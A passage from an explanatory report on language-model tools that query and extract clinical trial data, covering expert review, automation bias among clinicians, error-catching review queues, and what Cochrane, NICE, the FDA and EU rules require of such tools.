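If a tool only returns "I can't answer that", the user doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, search elsewhere or give up. If the table has no suitable column, the tool should identify the missing information. If a question about endpoints could refer to two columns, it should show both and let the user choose. If the tool has written a query but has low confidence in it, it could send the query to a reviewer, much as EviSearch uses disagreement between its agents to flag cells for review.

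Someone has to handle the questions the tool declines. At the coverage Sentinel reached with GPT-4o at λ = 1, it would decline 45 of every 100 questions, so a hospital that adopted such a tool would still need its analyst.

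## Expert review and sign-off

The designers of these tools want a qualified person to check the output before anyone relies on it. That person would handle the questions the tool declines and review the answers it gives. How much this helps depends on what the expert approves and whether people notice mistakes in output that looks finished.

### Three different tasks

"Expert review" can mean approving one answer, correcting a value, or approving a rule that the tool will use again. Mistakes spread much further in some of these tasks than in others:

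| Task | Example of a mistake | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one answer | Accepting a list of small cell lung trials that leaves out CASPIAN | Whoever uses that list |
| Correct a value | Entering the wrong control treatment in the evidence table | Every later question that reads that cell |
| Approve a rule | Accepting a program that gives tremelimumab the wrong class | Every later question of that kind, including questions about trials that curators add later |

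In FD-SCoPE, as in FD-NL2SQL, an approved query joins the bank of examples, so a doctor who meant only that one list looked fine has also approved a pattern for later queries.

FD-SCoPE also turns corrected values into rules. It groups the corrections by attribute and source field, and the language model writes a program that reproduces them. If there are at least six distinct values, the tool holds back 30% of them as a test. The program must match at least 90% of the values it was written from and 90% of the held-back ones, and the model gets up to four attempts. Some rules are look-up lists, such as drug names and their classes, which held-back entries can't test. FD-SCoPE accepts such a list if it matches 95% of all the corrections.

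A program that passes enters the bank marked as approved, even though the expert may have seen only the values. Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that expert approval of learned rules should be required. That approval is meaningful only if the tool shows the expert the rule itself, as a separate item.

EviSearch separates corrections to individual values from changes to the written notes its agents consult. If an agent misread one publication, the correction applies only to that cell. If the reviewer and the agents understood a column differently, EviSearch proposes an edit to the notes. It logs who made the edit and why, and records which version of the notes each extraction run used, so a team that later regrets an edit can find every value produced under it.

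A sign-off should also record what the expert checked. "I compared the four classes with the drug names" is a useful statement, but that check wouldn't reveal a missing trial.

### EviSearch's review queue

Checking every cell of an evidence table against the publications takes almost as long as filling in the table by hand. EviSearch therefore sends reviewers only the cells on which its two extraction agents disagree and the values its verifier could not reproduce. Ahuja and colleagues build on work by Khan and colleagues, who found that agreement between two language models separates accurate extractions from inaccurate ones. EviSearch's two agents read the publication in different ways, so they tend to make different mistakes.

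The queue contains 15.6% of all cells and 40% of the errors, and 27% of the cells in it are wrong. In a table of 1,000 cells, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Cells | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 156 | 42 | 114 |
| Outside the queue | 844 | 63 | 781 |
| Whole table | 1,000 | 105 | 895 |

Fixing all 42 wrong cells in the queue raises accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%. These percentages are a little higher than the error counts alone would give because partly correct cells earn partial credit. The other 63 errors stay in the table and are not marked as doubtful.

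The queue is still a good use of a reviewer's time. Reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise EviSearch's accuracy only to 93.00%. Using the search agent alone, which is slightly more accurate than the full system, and reviewing its cells at random would reach 93.47%, which is 1.75 points less than the queue.

Reviewers can also check the 478 cells that both agents left empty, which brings accuracy to 98.04%. Checking one of these cells improves accuracy only about a quarter as much as checking a queued cell, and it probably takes longer because the reviewer has to search the publication to confirm that a value is absent. The extra work may still be worthwhile for a guideline panel, because any values that both agents missed would be in these cells.

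All of these figures assume that reviewers fix every wrong cell they look at. Ahuja and colleagues calculated them without using actual reviewers and describe them as a bound on what is attainable. If reviewers caught only half of the errors in the queue, accuracy would reach about 93.5%. Reviewers could also wrongly change correct cells, and doing so to 5% of the 114 correct cells would add about six errors.

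Nearly three-quarters of the values queued for review are correct, and some of the disagreements between agents are trivial. In one example from the paper, the agents differ over "ADT" and "ADT alone" (ADT is the hormone-lowering treatment for prostate cancer). A reviewer who has just clicked through a dozen of these could easily miss a real error.

### When corrections become rules

Reviewers would save more time if the tool learned from their corrections. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested this by splitting their derived-attribute questions into 299 for feedback and 1,201 for testing. They supplied the correct values for the 299, and FD-SCoPE used them to write 24 programs and store 72 trial-selection queries. It then answered the other 1,201 questions:

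| Result on the 1,201 unseen questions | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for derived values | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| Individual values correct | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Every row correct | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| F1 for finding the trials | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The corrections improved the derived values but did not improve trial selection, despite the 72 stored queries. A tool that omitted CASPIAN before the feedback would probably have omitted it afterwards.

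To check whether FD-SCoPE had learned rules or just memorized answers, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. This is encouraging for a living review, which keeps adding trials whose values no expert has corrected yet.

The gains varied widely by attribute. F1 rose from 19% to 72% for the name of the control regimen and from 14% to 66% for the chemotherapy backbone, but 20 of the 31 attributes changed by less than one percentage point. Because the big gains came on free-text fields, much of what FD-SCoPE learned was probably the answer key's wording. Learning that wording is still useful, because reviewers want one convention throughout the table.

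EviSearch had a smaller gain in accuracy, from 89.91% to 91.70%, after three rounds of review of its column definitions and the addition of notes. One author stood in for the table's owner without seeing the answer key, which is closer to real use than supplying perfect corrections.

Reusing rules can also do harm. On the 17 anti-VEGF questions, a rule from a neighboring attribute cut F1 from 100% to 5.9%. Since 5.9% is one in 17, FD-SCoPE most likely went from answering all of them correctly to getting 16 completely wrong. This lowered the overall average by only about 1.3 points, so a team that watched only the average would have seen a substantial improvement and missed the failure.

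An expert reviewing this rule might well have approved it. FD-SCoPE tests a program on corrections for the attribute the program was written for, and the rule may have been perfectly good for that attribute. The expert would also have needed to know where else the tool would apply the rule.

A simple safeguard would be to rerun questions with approved answers before accepting a new rule, and show the expert any answers that change. The researchers put a fifth of the questions on each attribute into the feedback set, so it should have included about four on anti-VEGF drugs. Rerunning those four would probably have exposed the problem.

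No clinician used FD-SCoPE in this study. The simulated corrections came from the answer key, so they were always right and consistent, whereas two oncologists might well describe the same control regimen differently. The tool's own test can't catch a mistake that an expert repeats, because the held-back values would contain it too. The experiment is good evidence that correct feedback carries over to new questions. It didn't measure how long experts take to give that feedback or how often they get it right, which Roy Choudhury and colleagues plan to study with real reviewers.

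### What happens when doctors get wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers measure it by giving people wrong suggestions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Everyone was free to ignore the advice and use other resources.

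The physicians with normal advice chose the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. Because the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the difference in those cases was probably about twice the average difference, or nearly 30 points for the top diagnosis.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals that addresses this question. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

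Experience helps, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

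| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so judging reviewers by their usual results would have shown little difference. The difference appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and then even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images.

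Newer studies mostly agree that training matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more training strongly protected residents against automation bias in a randomized breast imaging simulation. The study included only 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The people who gain most from such a tool may therefore also be the least able to reject its mistakes.

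The physicians in these experiments were diagnosing difficult cases and couldn't look up the answer, whereas an EviSearch reviewer can compare an extracted value such as "14 months" with a highlighted sentence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, so reviewers should do better on extracted values than the physicians did on diagnoses. Checking whether a list omits a trial is much harder, and reviewers are most likely to defer to the tool on that task.

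Reviewers also know that a cell in the queue is doubtful, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had no such warning. The 63 errors outside the queue are in cells that show the agents agreed, which signals that those cells are reliable.

### Trials of human-checked extraction

Experiments with planted errors show what can go wrong, but a review team also wants to know whether people working with a model do better than people working alone.

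Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with the traditional process in six ongoing systematic reviews. Blinded assessors judged the results. The design is strong because it tests the whole process under real conditions, including any automation bias the verifiers had.

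Gartlehner and colleagues also report that classifying errors required subjective judgment and that tracking the time people spent was difficult. Small differences in accuracy or speed between such processes therefore deserve some caution.

*TrialMind* also uses language models within a workflow that experts supervise. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier work on searching, screening and extraction in which showing experts the intermediate steps improved speed and quality. The experts could edit those steps, which gave them a more active role than approving a finished answer.

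A newer trial found more modest time savings. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, participants extracted data on emerging infectious diseases with and without a language model. The model saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per task, or about 23%, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved.

In that trial, all nine extractions made with the model and all 11 made without it were correct. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is safe and maintains data quality, but 20 extractions are too few to support that conclusion. Because the final results contained no wrong values, the trial also can't show how often reviewers would miss an error.

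### Time saved and time spent

Once a model can extract data in seconds, most of the remaining time goes to review. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that the model took 26.6 seconds per study. Human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes, which was still 22 minutes faster than extraction by people alone.

Reviewers may therefore be strongly tempted to save more time by checking less carefully. In the same study, the model's values matched human extraction 91% of the time in one review and 89% in another. For roughly one value in ten, someone had to work out which value was correct, and a reviewer in a hurry could simply accept the model's.

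EviSearch's table has 133 columns, so its queue contains about 21 cells per publication. Ahuja and colleagues did not time any reviewers, but at a guess of one minute per cell, reviewing the queue would take 21 minutes per publication. Adding the empty cells would bring that to nearly an hour and a half, and checking every cell would take over two hours. The proportions don't depend on the one-minute guess, as long as the cells take about equally long to review.

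The time a question-answering tool saves depends partly on how many answers someone has to redo. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to answer a question by hand, and a third of the tool's answers contain an error, as with FD-SCoPE's derived attributes. Redoing the wrong answers from scratch takes an average of 10 minutes per question, so the tool saves time only if reviewing an answer takes less than 20 minutes.

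Checking four drug classes takes far less time than that. Making sure no trial is missing can mean repeating the search by hand, which takes up all the time the tool saved. Reviewers under time pressure will probably check the labels and not repeat the search.

Doctors in a clinic have even less time. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes a study from around 2000 in which family physicians spent an average of under two minutes looking for answers to the questions they pursued. In a study from 2022, 32% of questions took more than five minutes to answer with online resources, which is too slow for use with a patient, according to the blog. Two minutes is not enough to check a query and a list of trials properly. By contrast, a systematic review takes five experts and 67 weeks on average, according to Roy Choudhury and colleagues,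 so a few hours of careful checking would add little to the total.

### Who counts as an expert

Expert review requires an available expert, and the obvious candidate is the clinician who asked the question. A study of OpenEvidence, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, suggests that this clinician often works outside the field the question is about.

Patel and colleagues analyzed about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's field, depending on the specialty. Emergency medicine had the highest share. Among surgeons, 70% of questions were about nonsurgical topics, according to Common Sense Family Doctor.

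Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of these questions concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers, followed by residents and fellows.

The figures probably overstate the lack of expertise. Emergency doctors treat heart attacks, strokes and infections every day, so a question about the heart can count as outside their field even though it is a normal part of their job. A language model sorted the questions by topic, and some of its labels will be wrong. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, although it's hard to see why the company would want to exaggerate how often users ask about unfamiliar subjects.

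Patel and colleagues did not examine whether the answers were right or how clinicians used them, so their study can't show how many people accepted a wrong answer. But it makes sense that people turn to such a tool for subjects they know less well, where they are least likely to notice an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* is consistent with this, reporting that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

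Even an expert may not check an answer that matches what they already thought. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which covers 11 studies, found that the tool often reinforced clinicians' decisions rather than changing them. The clinicians may already have been right, or the tool may have repeated an assumption in the question. In the second case, its agreement would make clinicians more confident without giving them more evidence.

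A medical degree is therefore too loose a qualification for a reviewer. The knowledge that matters depends on the task:

- To approve a list of small cell lung trials, a reviewer must know the field well enough to notice that CASPIAN is missing.
- Correcting an extracted value takes someone who can read a trial report and has studied the column's definition. A trained data extractor may do this better than a busy oncologist.
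- Approving a rule about drug classes takes knowledge of pharmacology and the ability to read a short program, which may mean two people.

The errors in OpenEvidence's drug recommendations are a good example of why the reviewer's specialty matters. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy found a dangerously high dose, an error one would expect pharmacists to notice. A surgeon who asked the same question might have had no reason to doubt the answer.

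### Keeping reviewers effective

Some of these problems come from how a tool presents its output, so designers can do something about them.

Reviewers could be asked to answer before they see the tool's answer. EviSearch already requires this of its reconciliation agent, but it shows human reviewers the three candidate values, the agents' verdicts and the highlighted passage all at once. This makes most cells easy to settle, but it also encourages reviewers to pick one of the candidates, even though all three may be wrong. EviSearch could hide the candidates until the reviewer has entered a value. This would take longer, so it might make sense only for the most important columns, such as survival results.

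The same idea could help with omissions. Before seeing a list of small cell lung trials, an oncologist could write down the ones they expect. Someone who had written "IMpower133, CASPIAN" would notice immediately if CASPIAN was missing. This works only for trials the reviewer already knows, but it takes less than a minute, and few other checks on omissions take so little effort.

Timing also matters for tools that doctors use during a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and reports signs of overreliance. This is consistent with the idea that people should form their own view before seeing a tool's suggestions, although the experiment did not compare early suggestions with late ones.

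A team can also plant known errors among the items for review. If it adds 20 wrong values and the reviewer catches 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, and EviSearch's expected accuracy after review would be about 94.3% instead of 95.22%. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so the team would need to keep planting errors and combine the results over time.

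The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, such as a result from the wrong treatment arm, a blank cell where the publication reports a value, or a list with one trial removed. An obvious error, such as a survival time of 900 months, would test very little. The software must remove every planted error before anyone uses the table, and keep the tool from learning from them. Otherwise, if a reviewer approved a planted error, FD-SCoPE could turn it into a rule.

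The studies of SCoPE, FD-NL2SQL, FD-SCoPE and EviSearch did not test either method on people. Both look promising based on experiments on automation bias, and planting errors also provides a measure of how well it works.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of cells from outside the queue. In the 1,000-cell example, about 7.5% of the cells outside the queue are wrong, so a team that carefully checked 50 randomly chosen ones would find at least one error about 98% of the time. Errors outside the sample would remain, but the team could roughly estimate how many there are, which it can't do from the queue alone.

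Finally, the tool could record whether reviewers open the source before approving a value. Nonalgorithmic suggests measuring how often clinicians check an answer and whether they keep checking as their trust grows. EviSearch's reviewers can settle most cells without going through the publication, so failing to open it doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless. But if a reviewer approves 200 values in ten minutes without opening any sources, the team should have someone else check a sample before treating the table as reviewed.

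## What evidence-synthesis bodies and regulators require

The rules for a tool that queries trial records depend on how people use its answers. Cochrane and its partners set expectations for systematic reviews, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets them for evidence that companies submit to it. Medical device regulators get involved when software guides patients' treatment.

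### Who is responsible for a review

The main guidance for reviewers is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), a set of three papers. The first makes recommendations for everyone involved, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the team posted a first version in September 2024 and the three papers in summer 2025, and has updated them twice since.

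Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* announces a joint position statement that supports RAISE. Cochrane wrote the statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also set standards for evidence reviews. The four organizations published it on November 11, 2025, according to *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a notice from New York Medical College's library.

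Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, lists the statement's four expectations:

1. Reviewers remain responsible for their research, including the decision to use AI.
2. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor or integrity of the review.
3. They report its use fully.
4. They use it with human oversight.

If FD-SCoPE leaves out CASPIAN and a team publishes the incomplete list, the team is therefore responsible for the error. The statement also urges developers to document their tools' limitations and possible biases, but that doesn't shift the responsibility to them.

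Flemyng writes that reviewers who meet the first three expectations have also met the fourth, human oversight, so it adds no further requirement. Human oversight here means deciding deliberately how to use and check a tool, and justifying that decision. Reviewers don't have to show what share of the tool's errors their checks catch.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Under RAISE, reviewers first look into a tool's purpose, training and test data, validation, ease of use, transparency, and terms of use. They then decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations, or not proceed. The current recommendation for every tool based on a language model is to proceed with mitigations, so a team has to check the outputs or validate the tool within its own review.

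Thomas and Hair distinguish verification from validation. Tasks such as drafting text or translating a search query require verification, which means checking whether particular outputs are correct. Screening studies, extracting data and assessing quality require validation, which means testing whether the tool performs well enough for the review in question.

EviSearch extracts data, so it needs validation. FD-SCoPE is harder to classify because it translates a question into a query, but that query determines which trials are included, much as screening does. It seems to need validation too, because checking the trials a query returned would not reveal the ones it missed.

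Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list reasons to consider not using a tool. One is that nobody can monitor or audit its outputs. The trial tools do well on this point because they store traces. Another is that the performance claims come only from the developer's validation, which is true of the main published results for SCoPE, FD-NL2SQL, FD-SCoPE and EviSearch.

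RAISE gives reviewers the example of two medical students, one who scored 95% on an exam after seeing a leaked copy and one who scored 68% without cheating. FD-SCoPE's developers had access to the benchmark questions while they built it, so its scores need confirmation on questions the developers have never seen. RAISE also calls for evaluators to consider the stability of a model's responses, which the FD-SCoPE study did not measure.

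### How good is good enough

There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be. The most concrete numbers come from CESAR, a Cochrane study that will test AI tools in about 15 review updates. Flemyng gives the thresholds at which the researchers will stop using a tool:

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if even the most optimistic estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
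| Specificity of full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity of data extraction | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Major errors in extracted data | Above 3% | Above 2% |
| Usability score | Below 57 | Below 75 |

Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that a tool correctly rejects. The most optimistic estimate is the better end of the 95% confidence interval. If a tool finds 18 of 20 relevant studies (90%), the interval reaches at least 97%, so the researchers would carry on. If it finds 180 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval reaches only about 94%, so they would stop.

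CESAR's screening task differs from selecting rows in a table, so its thresholds are only a rough guide for FD-SCoPE. The tool's sensitivity would easily meet the thresholds on derived-attribute questions (99.3%) but not on recorded-field questions (67.4%). Flaws in the recorded-field questions probably lowered the second score.

Even if reviewers fixed every error in EviSearch's queue, about 63 of every 1,000 cells would still be wrong. To stay within the 3% limit, fewer than half of those errors could be major. Ahuja and colleagues don't grade errors by severity in that way, so a team would have to do it.

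### What reviewers must report

Reviewers who follow Cochrane's template for reporting AI use give the tool's name, version, developer, purpose and date of use. They also describe its known limitations, how they validated it for their review, and how people checked its outputs. A good audit log supplies most of the first five items. A living review should also report the version of the evidence table.

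TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a reporting guideline with 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies of language models in healthcare, such as the evaluation of FD-SCoPE. Following it makes a study easier to judge, but a well-reported study can still test a tool on unrealistic questions.

### Evidence submitted to NICE

NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use, and companies send it evidence on their products. *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (NICE, 2024) covers these submissions, including any systematic reviews in them, but not the evaluation of products that themselves use AI.

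Companies should use AI only when it has demonstrable value. They should discuss their plans with NICE, keep a capable and informed person involved, validate the method, and declare how they used it. They remain accountable for everything they submit. They should also report the risks they found and show how they protected the system against attacks such as prompt injection. Evidence of read-only execution would help show this protection.

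NICE also wants companies to present more explainable, common methods first if those are potentially robust. Query-based selection fits this preference well and is easier to defend than values that a model derived row by row. Once an analyst has checked the SQL, the company can submit it as an ordinary database query that anyone with the table can run without the model.

NICE's *How this position statement was developed* describes the use of language models for data extraction as "less well established" than their use in searching and screening. That assessment dates from 2024 and may be too cautious now. NICE plans to replace the statement, and its *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets a March 2027 deadline for a new methods framework covering evidence generation, synthesis and review.

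### The four US criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026. The January 6 version replaced the 2022 version, which critics said imposed conditions that the law did not, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current version, from January 29, makes a minor correction.

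Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify for the exemption:

| Criterion | A tool that queries published trials |
|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces | Meets it |
| It displays or analyzes medical information, such as peer-reviewed studies | Probably meets it |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Meets it if it offers options without directing treatment |
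| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations | Depends on what the tool shows |

A table that a model filled in is less certain to meet the second criterion. The FDA expects other medical information to be verified as accurate and "not omitting material information", in the same way as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines. If the model misread some publications and nobody checked the cells, the table may not meet that standard even though its sources do.

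The fourth criterion exists so that professionals rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA considers it unmet if a decision is critical and urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency also warns of automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. For example, a professional could fail to consider a treatment because the software left it off a list.

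### Whether a query and its rows would be enough

One of the FDA's examples is very close to a trial-table tool. The software takes a patient's diagnosis and demographics, analyzes outcomes in a database of clinical studies, and gives a doctor a ranked list of approved cancer drugs. It meets the fourth criterion because it supplies the information in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column shows how much of this a displayed SQL query and its source rows would cover:

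| What the doctor receives in the example | What a query and its rows provide |
|---|---|
| How the software selected the studies | The conditions applied to the table, but not how trials got into it |
| The full study reports | A trial identifier, but no report unless the tool links to one |
| A summary of each study's strength | Patient numbers and the comparison arm, if the tool displays those columns |
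| The studies that best match the patient | Nothing, unless the tool compares them with the patient |
| The reason for the ranking | Nothing, unless the query computes the ranking |
| Warnings from the drugs' labels | Nothing |

Showing only a query and its rows would probably not satisfy the FDA. In a similar FDA example about depression treatments, the software fails partly because the doctor can't get the full study reports and partly because it doesn't identify the best-matching studies. EviSearch's page references would help with the first problem if the doctor can open the publication.

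The agency also recommends describing the software's logic in plain language, reporting validation results and flagging missing data. SQL is not plain language to most doctors. Reporting FD-SCoPE's validation results would mean telling doctors that only 67.0% of its derived-attribute answers had every trial and every derived value right. A drug class taken from the model's memory is also a problem unless the tool cites a reference for it.

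These are recommendations, and developers can take another approach if it lets professionals independently review the basis for the software's output. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to check whether professionals can do this. Such testing would suit a tool for querying trial records, since even people who knew SQL overlooked errors in queries they could see.

### Where evidence review becomes patient-specific advice

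Roy Chowdhury and colleagues intend SCoPE for evidence review and not for decisions about individual patients. The same table could serve both purposes, so the legal treatment depends on what the software is meant to do with it. Based on the FDA's examples, US rules would probably treat these requests as follows:

| Request | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Which phase 3 small cell lung trials tested a PD-L1 inhibitor? | Evidence review, with no advice about a patient |
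| Which publications are relevant to this patient? | Decision support, exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| Rank the approved drugs for this patient | Decision support, exempt only if the doctor can also review the basis for the ranking |
| Tell me which drug to give this patient | Usually a device, because it directs treatment |
| Read this patient's scan and suggest drugs | A device, because it analyzes an image |

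As an exception to the fourth request, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that gives such recommendations to patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the exemption.

A disclaimer helps establish what a tool is for, but doesn't determine it alone. If a hospital built FD-SCoPE into its patient records and filled in each patient's diagnosis automatically, the tool would be supporting treatment decisions whatever its designers had intended. A doctor can also ask a question to guide a patient's care without mentioning the patient. "Which regimens were tested in people over 75 with small cell lung cancer?" could come from a guideline panel or from a doctor treating a 78-year-old. FD-SCoPE's scope check can't distinguish these two cases, and returning the trials is a reasonable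 response to both.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes a similar distinction. It treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as guiding a patient's treatment. A tool that only searches published trials for reviewers would probably not count as a device. Software that informs treatment decisions normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before the manufacturer can sell it.

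An AI tool that needs that assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, which adds requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to August 2, 2028. A tool used only for evidence review has far fewer obligations. If it works as a chatbot, the main one, from August 2026, is to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI.

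British rules may also change. In September 2026, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published recommendations for a future framework in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

### Making the case that a tool is safe

A developer can collect the evidence on a tool in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim about the system, test results and other facts as evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Writing it out makes gaps easier to find, because each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

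Two standards require safety cases for health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organization that deploys the software, such as a hospital. The manufacturer and the deploying organization must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with training in risk management, and keep a log of hazards, their causes and the measures that control them. Both standards cover software used in health and social care, so they probably wouldn't apply to a university team that uses a tool only for a systematic review, though the team could still use the same method.

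For a trial-table tool, the hazard log should include a relevant trial going missing without any warning. A developer might make this claim about it: "For questions about cancer type, drug, phase and year, at least 95% of answers contain every matching record in the table." The safety case could look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The query contains the conditions in the question and no others | Real questions from clinicians, with answer keys that experts checked by hand |
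| The query covers every label for the same disease or drug | A list of alternative labels that an oncologist has reviewed |
| The database applies the query to the whole table | Tests for row limits, timeouts and records lost when tables are joined |
| Nobody has changed the table through the tool | Write commands sent to the query guard, with a disposable copy behind it |
| Users notice when a condition is missing | A test in which clinicians see traces with planted errors |

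The last row shows whether users would catch some of the remaining failures, so it belongs in the case as a control on the hazard, not as support for the 95% figure.

FD-SCoPE's published results don't support the claim. Leaving aside whether the derived values were correct, it selected exactly the right trials for 84.3% of the derived-attribute questions and 63.3% of the recorded-field questions. The share of complete answers is higher, because some other answers included all the right trials plus some extra ones. The researchers don't report that share, though they could probably calculate it from their existing results.

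A new test wouldn't have to be large. If a tool returned every matching record for each of 59 randomly chosen questions, the developer could be 95% confident that it does so for at least 95% of such questions, because a tool with a lower rate would pass less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). A test that allowed one incomplete answer would need 93 questions. The questions have to resemble the ones clinicians will ask, and someone has to search all 159 records by hand to build each answer key.

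The result would apply only to the version the developer tested. A new language model could write different queries, and a new batch of trials could introduce labels that the catalogue doesn't link to the old ones. The team would have to rerun the test after changing the model and review the list of labels at every table update.
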